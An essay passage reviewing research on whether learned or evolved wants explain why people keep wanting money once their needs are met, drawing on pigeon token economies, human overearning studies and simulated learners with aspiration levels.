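Rigoli argues that the human brain has such a process, and that the cached value of a stimulus can enter the reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to each outcome. He suggests that this process evolved as a shortcut. A hunter can't work out every consequence of an action, any more than a chess player can, so it can help to treat something that usually leads to good results as a goal in itself.

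Rigoli's main evidence is an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues. Rats learned that a signal came before sugar water, and the experimenters then made the sugar water unattractive by pairing it with a drug that causes sickness. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the signal. Rigoli concludes that they wanted the signal for itself. But they would have behaved the same way if the signal had simply kept its cached value from before the sugar water was paired with the drug. Rigoli also reports that animals gradually stop working for such signals when no natural reward ever follows. This counts against the idea that they want the signals for themselves, though the fading may be limited to the place where it happened. Learned responses that have died out in one cage can return in another, but researchers have not established whether the same is true of learned goals.

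People may also acquire goals by watching others. Rigoli describes a study of children aged three to five who at first did no better at a task when they could earn a plastic disc. After watching other children receive discs, they did improve when they could earn one. Nobody had ever exchanged the discs for anything. Rigoli takes this as the best evidence so far that people can adopt each other's ends. The children may instead have supposed that the discs were useful for something, or have wanted them because the others had some, which would be a comparative want.

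A programmer can put a means directly into an artificial agent's reward. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give an example in which even a slight confusion of means with ends makes the agent perform very badly, judged by what people really wanted.

To tell whether a person values money for its own sake or only because of what it used to buy, an experimenter would have to keep giving them money long after it had stopped buying anything they wanted. The same test would work for an animal given tokens. The value would fade only if it was left over from what the money or tokens used to buy.

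## Whether learned value survives when needs are met

If people want money only because they have learned what it brings, they should want it less once they need nothing more from it. Experimenters have tested this idea with tokens that an animal or a person earns and later exchanges for a backup reward such as food. To find out how much the tokens' appeal depends on need, experimenters can satisfy the learner's hunger while the tokens still buy food. They can also make the tokens worthless while the learner is still hungry and measure how long the learned value lasts.

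### Tokens that match the need of the day

*Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy* (DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1936 experiment in which the psychologist John Wolfe let chimpanzees choose between yellow poker chips, which bought water, and black ones, which bought peanuts. Wolfe withheld either food or water for 16 hours before each test, switching between them every two days. All three chimpanzees tested this way generally chose the chips that bought whatever they had gone without. Other chimpanzees showed a stronger preference after 24 hours without one and a helping of the other.

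So the appeal of a chip changed with the animal's needs, but this doesn't prove that the chimpanzees worked out each chip's value afresh. Since hunger and thirst alternated, they could have learned from experience that black chips were worth more on hungry days and yellow ones on thirsty days. Wolfe also had no chip that bought both peanuts and water, so he couldn't test a generalized reinforcer.

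In an experiment by DeFulio and colleagues, six pigeons pecked a key to light small lamps that served as tokens. Green lamps bought grain, red lamps bought water, and white lamps bought either. When the birds had free grain at home but little water, they spent 92% of their white tokens on water. For part of each session they could earn tokens only on the food side of the chamber, where they earned about two white tokens for every green one. They then walked to the other side to spend the white tokens on water.

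Two of the six birds also kept saving up green tokens, although they could eat all the grain they wanted at home. This could be a sign that learned value outlasts need, or the birds may simply have wanted some grain while drinking. The second explanation would account for why they saved more green tokens in the same conditions in which they saved more tokens for water, and DeFulio and colleagues suggest that food and water go together for a pigeon.

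In later work, the white tokens proved useful in much the way money is. In *Substitution Effects in a Generalized Token Economy with Pigeons*, Andrade and Hackenberg (2017) raised the number of pecks needed to earn any token on the food side from 5 to 50. The birds then earned white tokens on the water side, where each still took 5 pecks, and exchanged them for grain. One bird switched only when tokens on the food side took 100 pecks.

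It is less clear that generality makes a token more attractive when it offers no practical advantage. At equal prices, three of Andrade and Hackenberg's four birds earned mostly white tokens, while the fourth earned mostly green and red ones. Tan and Hackenberg (2015), in *Pigeons' Demand and Preference for Specific and Generalized Conditioned Reinforcers*, raised prices in steps from one peck towards a maximum of 1,500 to see how hard six other pigeons would work for each kind of token. Demand was strongest for food tokens, then general tokens, then water tokens, even though a general token can buy everything a food token can. One possible reason is that spending a general token took an extra peck to choose between food and water. Whatever the reason, the result does not support the idea that pairing a token with several rewards makes it worth more than a token paired only with the best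 of them.

### What pigeons do when food and water are free

In all these experiments the birds still lacked something they could get with tokens. Andrade and Hackenberg met the need for both food and water. Their four pigeons worked in daily 90-minute sessions and earned a token for every five pecks. At first the birds had to earn all their food and water in the sessions, and they earned an average of 236 tokens a day. After the experimenters gave them free food and water in their home cages, the average fell to 44, less than 19% of what it had been.

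The fall was steeper for water. When the birds depended on the sessions, they spent 77% of their tokens on food, about 182 of the 236. When food and water were free, they earned and spent 93% of their tokens on the food side, about 41 of the 44. So they bought less than a quarter as much food as before and almost no water.

The pigeons may have still earned 44 tokens because the tokens had kept some value of their own, or because the birds wanted a little more grain. They could still exchange the tokens for grain, and for an hour and a half they had no other way to get any. A pigeon that has eaten freely in the morning may well peck 220 times in a session for 44 short turns at the grain.

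Andrade and Hackenberg could separate these explanations because they also made the tokens worthless. The birds could still light the lamps, but trying to exchange them only turned off the lamp and sounded a beep. Within a few sessions the birds had almost stopped earning tokens, whether or not food was free at home. If lighting a lamp had become rewarding in itself, they should have carried on.

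This is roughly what we would expect from cached value, since every failed exchange should lower it. The birds took a few sessions to stop, rather than the few exchanges the lunch-buying child in the earlier example would have needed, but the delay was only a matter of days.

Andrade and Hackenberg ran one more test with food and water freely available, this time with the token lamps switched off. Pecking still led to an exchange period and then to food or water, but the birds no longer saw any tokens. They kept responding at 78% of the previous rate, which suggests the tokens may have had little effect. Andrade and Hackenberg point out that other lights still came on just before the food and may have been enough to keep the birds pecking. It also took only one peck to open an exchange period, so the birds had little use for a record of what they had earned.

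The lamps do seem to matter when exchanges take more work. In experiments by DeFulio and colleagues, opening an exchange period could take 100 pecks or more. When it took more pecks, the birds saved up more tokens before each exchange, as a person who lives far from the shops makes fewer, larger trips. They saved far fewer tokens when the lamps were off.

A 1987 experiment by Lubinski and Thompson suggests that a general signal can motivate animals even when they don't need the rewards it signals. Pigeons that were neither hungry nor thirsty kept performing a task for a flashing light that had been paired with both food and water. But each test was a single session of only five trials, so the birds had little chance to learn that they didn't want the food or water.

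These experiments have limits as models of money. Four pigeons are a small sample, though each served as its own comparison and the experimenters repeated the change from scarce to free food. More importantly, the pigeons couldn't build up wealth. Their tokens were lamps, twelve on each side of the chamber, and they couldn't save them for next month. The pigeons had to exchange their tokens to get anything from them, so they quickly discovered when the tokens had become useless, while the hoarder described earlier never discovers this about his coins because he keeps them.

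### What a full stomach does to reward cues

People also meet signals of reward that they can't earn or spend, such as the smell of a bakery. Such cues can make a hungry animal work harder, even at tasks unrelated to that food. If they still did so after the animal had eaten its fill, that could help explain why people keep striving when their needs are met.

Corbit, Janak and Balleine tested this in rats in 2007. The rats learned that each of three sounds came before a different food. Separately, they learned two actions that each earned one of those foods, while no action earned the third. When the rats were hungry, the sound for the third food made them work harder at both actions, but the sound for either of the other foods mainly increased the action that earned that food.

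The experimenters then let the rats eat until they were full. This removed the general boost, but the specific effect remained. A sound that signalled a certain food still prompted the full rats to perform the action that earned that food.

The first result counts against the idea that reward cues sustain a general drive to strive once needs are met. The second leaves open a narrower possibility, that a familiar cue may still prompt a familiar action in someone who doesn't need the outcome. This might describe a rich man who checks share prices every time he passes a screen. It would explain his habit, but not why he would want a larger fortune.

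### Hunger, cravings and the pull of money

The closest human parallel to the pigeon experiments is Moher and colleagues' 2008 study of children with developmental disabilities. After eating a food, the children worked less for tokens that bought only that food. Tokens that bought several foods kept their effect better when the children had eaten their fill of only one.

This is good evidence for the first part of Skinner's theory, that a token with many uses depends little on any single need. It doesn't show that the token would have kept working if the children already had enough of everything. The results from the pigeons, which had free access to everything their tokens could buy, suggest that most of the effect would have disappeared.

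The desire for money might respond to hunger more directly. Briers, Pandelaere and colleagues proposed in 2006 that people process the desires for food and money in similar ways, so that one can strengthen the other. In their first experiment, hungry people were less likely to give to charity than people who had eaten. In the second, people in a room that smelled of food gave less money to a partner in a game. In the third, the experimenters stirred up some people's desire for money, and those people ate more sweets unless they were watching their weight.

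If hunger makes people want money more, a full stomach should make them want it a little less. But the evidence that hunger makes people keep their money has not held up well. In 2019, Häusser and colleagues reported four studies with a total of 795 people. Hungry participants had lower blood sugar and felt hungrier than the others, but they were not significantly less generous with either money or food. The studies did not exactly repeat the 2006 experiments, and generosity is an indirect measure of how much someone wants money, but the results still make the original finding hard to rely on.

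Another experiment suggests the opposite. In a commentary published with *Money as tool, money as drug*, Arthur Markman and colleagues describe approaching German smokers at the end of a long university lecture. Some students could go outside for a cigarette, while the others had to stay in the room with a cup of coffee, which increased their craving. Both groups could then buy raffle tickets for 25 pfennigs each. The prize was either three cartons of cigarettes or about the same value in cash, and the draw was a week away, so neither prize could relieve the students' immediate craving.

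Students who had just smoked bought tickets for the cash at a reasonable rate, but those craving a cigarette rarely did, even though the cash would have bought the same cigarettes. Someone who valued money by adding up everything it could do for them wouldn't do this. An urgent need, it seems, can keep people from thinking about money until that need is met. If so, people whose needs are all met might think about money more than people in the middle of a craving, even if their desire for it is no less limited.

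### Earning more than one can use

People sometimes keep earning even when they can see that they won't use what they earn. In experiments published in 2013 as *Overearning*, Christopher Hsee and colleagues had people listen to pleasant music for five minutes. They could earn each chocolate by interrupting the music with an unpleasant noise enough times. Afterwards they had five minutes to eat their chocolates and had to leave any they didn't eat.

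Hsee and colleagues let people give up pleasant music to earn chocolates by listening to bursts of noise. Some earned a chocolate for every 20 bursts, while others needed 120. The fast earners finished with almost eleven chocolates on average and ate about four. The researchers call this mindless accumulation. People seemed to work until they were tired of it, though they could have stopped once they had enough.

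The rules removed most of the usual reasons to keep earning, because nobody could save the chocolates, give them away or show them off later. The experiment is therefore some of the best evidence that people over-earn, but weaker evidence that their wants are unlimited. A person who always works until tired will earn a surplus whenever the work pays well, and may not want it. It would also be useful to know what the same people would do if they came back every day for a month. Most would presumably learn to stop at five or six chocolates.

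Earlier experiments that Hsee and others published in 2003 are closer to the case of money because they put a token between the work and the reward. People chose between a six-minute task that earned a tub of vanilla ice cream and a seven-minute task that earned a tub of pistachio. Most people preferred vanilla, and most chose the short task. But when the short task earned 60 points to exchange for the vanilla and the long one earned 100 points to exchange for the pistachio, many more chose the long task. The higher number of points led them to work longer for ice cream that most people like less.

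Nobody had ever used these points before, so the points had no cached value. People seem to have applied a rule that more points are better, which holds nearly everywhere else. A similar rule could affect how people deal with money. For example, someone who compares two jobs by salary may never ask what the difference would buy. The rule has no stopping point, because 200 points are better than 100 and 400 are better still. But the experiment doesn't show that people would still follow the rule after trying both kinds of ice cream a few times.

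Airline points may have a similar effect outside the laboratory. In another commentary on Lea and Webley, Simon Kemp and Randolph Grace report that New Zealanders in one survey were willing to pay a median of NZ$50 for 1,000 points, which were worth about NZ$12.50 based on the price of a cheap ticket. Members of the scheme were willing to pay more than non-members. Kemp and Grace suggest that the points keep much of the appeal of money but few of its uses. A simpler possibility is that people have little idea what a point is worth.

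### Money as tool and money as drug

Lea and Webley think that learned usefulness alone can't explain results like these. They sort explanations of money into the two families mentioned at the start: Tool Theory, in which money matters only for what it buys, and Drug Theory, in which it also triggers some natural motive directly, as saccharin does. They suggest that these motives are the human inclinations to trade and to play with objects.

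Lea and Webley classify Skinner's generalized reinforcer under Drug Theory. In Skinner's account, money gains its power merely through association with what it buys, and the person need not understand the connection. They also place Allport's self-sustaining motives under Drug Theory.

They cite several kinds of evidence. Children overestimate the size of coins compared with similar objects. After a decade of inflation, people in Britain remembered the same coins as larger when asked about them by their old names than by their new decimal names. People also show what economists call money illusion, responding partly to the number printed on their money and not only to what it will buy. People resist new coins and keep obsolete ones. Young British adults felt that cash was the wrong gift for their mothers, although it would let their mothers choose exactly what they wanted. In a brain-imaging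 study, the offer of immediate money activated regions associated with immediate reward, even though the money was credit for an online bookshop and the books would take days to arrive.

Much of this has little to do with whether people still want money after their needs are met. The size people remember a coin being is evidence about perception and memory. The rule against giving cash to one's mother makes money less welcome than its usefulness would suggest. Temporal-difference learning predicts the same brain response to any reliable signal of reward. Money illusion is more relevant, because it could be a cached value that hasn't been updated as prices changed. But someone can misjudge what a sum will buy and still lose interest in money that buys nothing.

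Lea and Webley acknowledge that when a currency collapses, people lose interest in it "precipitately". A few keep old notes for sentimental reasons, but most turn to dollars or some other money that works. Paul Romanowich and colleagues, who wrote one of the replies from behavioural psychologists, illustrate the same point with a 1923 photograph from Germany of a woman lighting her stove with banknotes. Those notes had bought food and shelter for years, so if long association were enough to make money desirable for its own sake, people should have been more reluctant to burn them.

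Lea and Webley also argue, in their response to the commentaries, that money has extraordinary power over people. They cite a 1953 experiment in which patients hung from a bar for as long as they could. The patients managed about 45 seconds at first, 75 with strong urging, and 110 when the experimenter held out a five-dollar bill. The increase is impressive, but five dollars was then worth about thirty in 2006 money, and the patients presumably wanted things it could buy.

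### The behaviourists' answer

Romanowich and colleagues hold that two familiar ideas, generalized reinforcement and extinction, can explain most of what Lea and Webley use Drug Theory to explain. Extinction is the decline of a learned behaviour after it stops being rewarded. They compare money to a computer, which people prize and think about a great deal because it has so many uses. Money also lets people get rewards later, when they may want them more. They think a token that has lost its backing may keep some influence, but typically not for long.

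Lea and Webley replied that this account went beyond what anyone had demonstrated. They agreed that a token paired with a reward can become rewarding. But experimenters had found it very hard to link one token to several rewards, so they had no evidence that such a token would work regardless of the animal's needs, or that it would be unusually powerful. Successful token schemes in hospitals did not settle this, because the patients already understood money.

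That was in 2006, and the pigeon experiments have since answered part of the objection. Pigeons learn to use one token for both food and water, and they keep earning it when they lack only one of the two. So the behaviourists were right that a generalized reinforcer is possible outside human culture. But the birds' preference for it at equal prices was mixed, and when they lacked neither food nor water, they earned less than a fifth as many tokens as before. The general tokens were useful tools for getting food and water, but they didn't become valuable independently of all need, as they would have to in order to explain a miser.

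Kemp and Grace raise the possibility that people earn money to avoid something bad, which none of the token experiments has tested. Animals can be extremely slow to give up avoidance behaviour. In 1953, Solomon and colleagues trained dogs to jump over a hurdle to escape an electric shock, and the dogs kept jumping vigorously long after the shocks had stopped.

The dogs could not find out that the danger had passed as long as they jumped in time, just as a once-poor miser who never risks spending cannot find out that he can now afford to. By contrast, a pigeon that exchanges a worthless token can tell immediately that it got no grain. Kemp and Grace suggest that a workaholic may be like the dogs, driven by fear of a poverty he may never have experienced.

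Lea and Webley accept that this kind of money motive could be hard to extinguish. It would explain why some people keep earning long after they are secure. It is less suited to explaining unlimited wanting, because fear of poverty mainly gives people a reason to keep what they have and to keep doing whatever has kept them safe. It gives them less reason to want a second hundred million, unless they have come to believe that no amount is safe.

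### Signposts or carriers of value

Both sides of this debate assume that money or a token takes on some of the power of the things it buys. Timothy Shahan questioned that assumption in a 2010 review of research on conditioned reinforcement. He explored the idea that a token works as a signpost. On this view, the token shows an animal that it is on the way to food and what to do next, but doesn't reward the behaviour that earned the token the way food does.

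One of his reasons comes from experiments on how well a behaviour withstands disruption, for example when the animal gets extra food beforehand. Animals persist more where they have received more food. If signals of food were rewards in their own right, receiving them more or less often should also change persistence, but it appears not to. Federico Sanabria makes the related point, in his commentary on Lea and Webley, that people do not treat a ringing telephone as a conversation, even when it announces a call they have been hoping for.

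The signpost account fits the test in which Andrade and Hackenberg switched off the token lamps, because a pigeon that has gone through the same sequence thousands of times should do nearly as well without one of the signs. It also explains why the birds saved fewer tokens without the lamps when each exchange took a lot of work, since the lamps showed how many they had earned. And it predicts the quick loss of interest in tokens that buy nothing, because on this account tokens matter only as signs of what they lead to.

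Temporal-difference learning shares features with both accounts. It treats a token's value as only a prediction of later reward, which makes the token like a signpost, but an unexpected token also reinforces behaviour, because the rise in predicted reward strengthens the action that produced the token. The two accounts differ most in their predictions about a token that has just lost its use. A learner with a cached value should keep working for the token for a while, whereas an animal that reads it as a sign should stop as soon as it knows that the token no longer leads to reward. The pigeons kept working for a few sessions, but this doesn't show which account is right, since the birds also needed time to find out that the exchange had stopped working.

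### How long learned value outlasts need

Whether learned value survives depends on whether the learner can find out that something has changed. Pigeons that could see their exchanges fail gave up within days, and Germans burned banknotes that no longer bought bread. When nothing reveals the change, learned behaviour can last far longer, as it did in Solomon's dogs and may in a saver who never spends.

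For most rich people, however, money still buys things, and they may expect that they or their children will need some of those things later. The pigeons were in a different position, because a bird with free grain at home gained nothing by saving tokens for old age. A person who keeps earning to meet a distant need is treating money as a tool, even if this looks odd to others. Winners of large prizes in the British lottery are perhaps the nearest human equivalent of the birds with free food, and most of them stopped work at once.

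The experiments therefore make it plausible that learning keeps people earning for some time after they could afford to stop, and for much longer if they are afraid or never test their fears. They give almost no support to the stronger claim that people come to want money without limit because it has long been associated with other rewards. None of the experiments let the learner see what others had earned, and each pigeon worked alone in its chamber.

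## Why evolution might have built wants that depend on comparison

According to the evolved explanation, people inherit wants that depend on comparison. If so, those wants must once have helped their ancestors leave more descendants.

### From relative success to relative wants

Suppose one inherited type of animal leaves 2 surviving offspring on average and another leaves 2.2, and both have plenty to eat. If the second type starts as 1% of the population, it will be the majority after 49 generations. The first type's share shrinks even though all its needs are met, because the second type leaves slightly more offspring. In Evonomics' *Human Nature*, David Sloan Wilson contrasts evolution, which always depends on relative fitness, with formal economic theory, which he thinks is based on absolute utility.

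But it doesn't follow that animals should want to outdo each other. A squirrel that gathers every nut it can will leave more offspring than a lazier squirrel, even if it never looks at what its neighbours have. For the evolved explanation to work, an animal that compares must do better than one that simply tries to get more. It may do better because some prizes go only to those who rank highest, or because comparison helps it judge its own choices or learn what is possible.

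### When the prize goes to the highest rank

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for things such as the house with the best view in town or the top job in an organisation. Even if economic growth gives everyone a bigger house, only one house can have the best view. For our ancestors, the most important positional good may have been a mate whom others also wanted.

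Suppose two rivals compete for a prize that each values at 100 units of effort, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. If both put in 10 units, each has an even chance and an expected gain of 40 after subtracting their effort. If one doubles their effort to 20, their chance rises to two-thirds and their expected gain to about 47, while the other's expected gain falls to about 23. The other now has reason to work harder too. Once both put in 25, neither can gain by changing their effort. Each still has an even chance, but their expected gain has fallen from 40 to 25.

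With ten rivals, the waste is greater. Each puts in 9 units of effort for a one-in-ten chance of winning a prize worth 100 units, so their combined effort equals 90% of the prize's value.

Effort in this contest is high but limited, because beyond a certain point the extra sacrifice outweighs the expected gain. If better tools halve the sacrifice each unit of effort requires, the two rivals will put in 50 units each instead of 25. They will sacrifice as much in total as before and have the same chances of winning. Similarly, a society could become far more productive and still work as many hours, with the gains going into larger houses that leave everyone's rank unchanged.

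Preston's *Toward an interdisciplinary science of consumption* describes a 2010 lecture in which the economist Robert Frank argued that when some people buy larger houses, they set a standard that their peers try to match and then exceed. Easy credit lets people join in even when they can't afford to. Frank proposed a progressive tax on luxury spending that would exempt savings. If he is right, such a tax could reduce everyone's spending without changing who has the biggest house.

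Preston also reports experiments by Griskevicius, Miller and colleagues in which people saw attractive faces or wrote about an ideal date. The men then chose to spend more on conspicuous items such as cars and watches. This fits the idea that display helps to win mates, but the effects of such brief prompts have often failed to replicate. The increase in spending also doesn't show that the men would never have enough.

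People could compete for rank without caring about it for its own sake. Someone who wanted only food and children could work out that rank helps to get both. An inherited want for rank would have helped mainly if our ancestors couldn't work this out reliably or quickly enough.

### Happiness as a measuring instrument

Rayo and Becker argue in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007) that comparison is useful even when rank brings no prize. They treat happiness as a tool for choosing between actions, and ask what design would lead a person to the best choices. They compare evolution to an employer who can't watch a worker and so pays for results. The pay is happiness, and the results are whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, such as food, health and sex.

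A forager chooses where to look for fruit and brings home an amount y, which depends partly on luck. Each amount produces a level of happiness V(y), and the forager picks the place with the highest expected happiness. Rayo and Becker assume two limits on happiness. It has a minimum and a maximum, which we can call 0 and 1, because a brain can produce only so much reward. The forager also can't distinguish two options whose expected happiness differs by less than some small amount, ε.

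Either limit alone would do little harm. If happiness had no maximum, it could rise so steeply with each piece of fruit that even small differences would be obvious. If the forager could detect any difference, any scale on which more fruit brought more happiness would work. With both limits, happiness has to rise steeply over the range where the important choices lie, so it must be flat elsewhere.

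Suppose one place yields 50 pieces of fruit on average and another 52, and each yield follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 5. Let ε be 0.05. If happiness rises evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 pieces, expected happiness differs between the two places by only 0.02, which is less than ε, so the forager can't tell them apart. Now suppose happiness is 1 for any amount above 51 and 0 for anything less. The better place brings happiness 58% of the time and the worse one 42%, a difference of 0.16, which the forager can easily detect.

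Rayo and Becker prove that a single step of this kind is the best design under their assumptions. As ε shrinks, the best position for the step approaches the amount a person can expect from their best available choice. They also show that the step becomes a smooth S-shaped curve if extreme happiness or misery strains the body.

The step has to move when conditions change. In a good year, the same two places might yield 80 and 82. With the step still at 51, the forager would be happy almost every day wherever they went, so they couldn't use happiness to judge which place was better. Moving the step to 81 would make them happy more often at the better place again.

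Where the step should be depends on what predicts the next result. Rayo and Becker work through several cases:

- If a person's circumstances drift slowly, yesterday's result is the best guide to today's, so the benchmark is yesterday's result. A forager who brought home 60 pieces yesterday will be happy today only with 60 or more.
- If good and bad luck strike everyone at once, as weather does, the benchmark is the average result of one's peers. This removes the effect of the weather and leaves a better measure of one's own choices.
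- If both are true, the benchmark is yesterday's own result plus the change in the peers' average. Someone who found 40 yesterday, while the average rose from 50 to 60, needs 50 today.

In the last case, people also get used to their neighbours' success. A person becomes much less happy when a neighbour becomes richer than they are, but the effect fades as they get used to the gap, so a neighbour who has always been richer does little harm to their happiness.

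This explains why satisfaction wouldn't last. Once a person always makes the best choice, their happiness depends only on luck, and on average it is the same after a lifetime of success as after a lifetime of failure. A lasting improvement brings a burst of happiness and then becomes the new standard, which makes this what we earlier called a receding want.

The model explains less about why people would want more without limit, because it assumes that more output always helps reproduction. Rayo and Becker note that the results are the same for any benefit that keeps rising with output, even if it rises ever more slowly. But if a tenth basket of fruit adds no descendants, there is no reproductive advantage in feeling happier with ten baskets than with nine. Endless wanting would require that more of something always helped reproduction, which is more plausible for rank among rivals than for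 fruit.

The moving benchmark could also weaken effort, because a person who understood that success now would raise the benchmark later might hold back to keep it low. Rayo and Becker reply that people tend to underestimate how quickly they will get used to things, so they may not see the advantage of holding back. Alternatively, the benchmark could depend on what a person knows they could have achieved, in which case holding back wouldn't lower it.

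### What other people's consumption reveals

A person can also learn from others before choosing. In *Information-Based Relative Consumption Effects*, Samuelson (2004) models how evolution could make people care about others' consumption to make up for what they don't know about their surroundings. Rayo and Becker explain that people in this model come to imitate others' consumption even though only their own absolute consumption matters for survival.

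Imitation could help when others have different information. Suppose a family thinks the coming winter is equally likely to be mild or harsh. Other families have seen different signs of the weather, and each eats freely with probability 0.8 if the winter will be mild and 0.2 if it will be harsh. Seeing one family eat freely raises the chance of a mild winter from 50% to 80%. If a second family has judged independently and also eats freely, the chance rises to 94%. A family that felt dissatisfied when it saw others eat well would eat more in mild winters, without having to reason about the weather.

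The signal would mislead people if others consumed a lot for other reasons. If families eat freely because they have seen each other do it, ten families may provide no more evidence than one. Spending by people with far higher incomes is also a poor guide to what others can afford. A preference that evolved among neighbours in similar circumstances could therefore push people to spend too much when they see how the very rich live.

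This want draws people towards what others consume, but not beyond it. Someone who already consumed more than everyone they knew would see no sign that they could consume even more. Imitation could help explain why people want what their neighbours have, but not why anyone wants to be the richest person in the world.

### Simulated learners that are never satisfied

In Rayo and Becker's model, comparison helps a person who already knows what each choice is likely to bring. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested whether it could also help a learner who has to find this out. They gave artificial agents a reward made of three parts:

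f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the reward from the task, such as 1 for reaching food. Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it has just taken, so r − Q compares the reward with what the agent expected. The aspiration level ρ is a target that the designers supply, and r − ρ compares the reward with that target. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part counts. Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of weights, along with different targets, and judged every agent only by the task reward it collected.

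The agents moved around a grid with walls, one square of food, some poison, and some sinkholes that were hard to leave. The table shows the average task reward that the best agent of each type collected in a 7-by-7 grid.

| Conditions | Task reward only | Expectations only | Target only | Expectations and target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put and the agent can stay with it | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
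| Agent moves to a random square after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food changes place every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

The target helps because it makes familiar, empty places unattractive. Suppose four squares lie in a row, with food in the last, and the target is 0.95. The agent gets no food in the first square, so its reward is −0.95 and it learns to value that square below zero. The second square still has a value of 0 because the agent hasn't tried it, so the agent moves on, and so on until it reaches the food. If the agent were rewarded only for food, it would value all the empty squares at 0 and wander back and forth between them.

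Comparison also helps when the food moves. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that gets a reward of 1 at every step comes to value the food square at 100. When the food disappears, that value takes a long time to fall below the values of nearby squares. An agent that compares its reward with a target of 0.95 gets only 0.05 per step from the same food, so it values the square at 5 and leaves much sooner. If it also compares results with its expectations, the value settles at about 1.04.

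These gains don't show that a learner has to be dissatisfied to explore well. Subtracting the same target from every reward lowers the value of every long-run plan by the same amount, so it doesn't change which plan is best. In an endless task, an agent with a fixed target makes exactly the same choices as an agent that has no target but starts with a suitably high estimate of every untried action. Its apparent discontent with familiar actions could equally be optimism about untried ones. Dubey and colleagues concluded from their own tests that comparison can't be reduced to this kind of optimism, but their learning rule implies that it can when the target is fixed.

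More sophisticated exploration can also do better than using a target. In another task, agents chose repeatedly between ten options with uncertain payoffs. Over 5,000 choices, the agent with no target earned 4,384, one with a fixed target earned 4,649, and one whose target rose in steps earned 4,796. But a standard method that favours options it has little data on earned 4,876 without any target.

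### The cost in happiness

Dubey and colleagues treat the reward f as the agent's happiness at each moment, which they admit is a simplification. On this measure, the agents that collected the most task reward were usually somewhat unhappy. Agents with very low targets were happy but did badly at the task. An agent with a target of −0.1 is happy on an empty square and will probably never find the food.

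In a version of the ten-option task where the payoffs kept drifting, the best agent was one whose wants never stopped growing. Its target started at 1.5 and rose by 0.005 after every choice. It earned about 34,600, compared with 32,200 for the agent with no target and 30,900 for the one with a fixed target, but its happiness kept falling.

Sometimes the unhappiness brought no benefit. When all ten options were nearly equally good, agents with targets chose no better than the agent without one, but were less satisfied throughout. In a larger grid where food was harder to reach, some agents with a fixed target began to avoid the food, because eating sent them back to starting squares that they had come to value very poorly. Comparing results with expectations prevented this, because a reward of zero counts as good when the agent expected something worse.

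Dubey and colleagues suggest that such useful habits of comparison may be deeply rooted in people and may help explain why rich societies consume so much. Their simulations support this only indirectly. The food never ran out and the agents could not accumulate anything, so the simulations had no equivalent of over-consumption or a growing fortune. The agents also never saw one another. The designers chose the number for the agents' aspiration level, though it might represent what a person's peers have.

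### A person alone and a person at the top

People can compare what they have with what others have or with what they had before, and these comparisons predict different behaviour. If people only wanted to catch up with their neighbours, neither a castaway nor the richest person in a town would have a reason to want more. If people compared themselves with their own past, the castaway could still want a bigger harvest than last year's, and the richest person could still want to be richer than before.

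| What the want depends on | Someone living alone | Someone at the top of their group |
|---|---|---|
| One's own past | Keeps wanting to improve | Keeps wanting to improve |
| The average of one's peers | Has no standard to meet | Is satisfied while clearly above average |
| Peers' gains as well as one's own past | Is left with only their own past | Is satisfied only if the lead doesn't shrink |
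| Prizes that go to the highest rank | Has nothing to compete for | Does enough to hold off rivals |
| Learning from others' consumption | Relies on what they know themselves | Sees no sign that more is possible |

If a castaway who already had plenty kept trying to beat last year's harvest, comparison with other people could not be the reason. Someone at the top who still wants more might be competing with their own past, protecting a lead, or comparing themselves with a new group, as when the richest person in a town begins to mix with national figures. This last possibility makes comparison with peers hard to test as an explanation, because a theorist can always suppose that a dissatisfied person has found richer peers. Rayo and Becker say they know of no satisfactory formal model of how people choose their comparison group.

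### Scarcity without comparison

Evolution could also have produced a limitless want that doesn't depend on comparison. In a commentary on *Money as tool, money as drug*, Ascoli and McCabe argue that food and opportunities for barter were scarce throughout human history and nobody could be sure of having them in the future, so it made sense for people to want more of both than they needed at the time. In a rich society, the same tendencies lead people to eat more than is good for them and work too much for money.

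Scarcity alone favours a large but limited reserve, since food beyond what would last through the longest possible famine is useless. But our ancestors may not have needed an inner sense of when to stop gathering. Meat rots, and people who move camp can keep only what they can carry, so a drive to gather whatever was available would have worked as well as a drive with a limit. Money in a bank doesn't rot or need to be carried, so the same drive could now continue indefinitely. This would explain why someone might accumulate money endlessly without comparing themselves to others.

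Animals that store food seem to have a more complicated drive. Preston describes research by David Sherry on birds that hide seeds for the winter. How much they store depends on the size of the food patch, how plentiful and variable food is, the time of day, the risk of starvation, and the drawbacks of carrying fat instead. If human saving evolved in a similar way, it should respond to risk and decline when people feel secure.

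Some evidence links acquisitiveness to insecurity in people. In experiments from Preston's laboratory, people could take as many imaginary goods as they liked, then discard any they no longer wanted. Next they had to reduce what was left to fit in a shopping cart, and finally in a paper grocery bag. Some people took very little, some took a great deal, and most were in between. Those who took more tended to be more anxious. But people sacrificed nothing by taking imaginary objects, and the link doesn't show whether anxiety makes people acquisitive.

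People also respond to danger differently depending on how they grew up. Preston reports that Griskevicius and colleagues had people read short newspaper articles about dangers in society. Those who had grown up with money became more cautious, but those who had grown up poor took more risks and favoured immediate rewards. A simple drive to build up reserves in hard times would make both groups save more.

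Lea and Webley doubt that a hoarding instinct explains the desire for money, because most people save less than they intend to and misers are rare. This is evidence against a strong drive to hoard in everyone. It is weaker evidence against a drive that varies widely between people, as Preston's results suggest, since only a minority of people in the lottery study wanted money without limit. Many people who save little may also want much more money to spend.

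### What would have been useful and what evolved

People are very unlikely to have evolved a want for money itself. Lea and Webley point out that money is only about 3,000 years old, and that people from cultures without it quickly learn to use it when they move to a place that has it. If evolution explains the desire for money, it must do so through an older want, such as a want for rank or reserves, that people have learned to associate with money.

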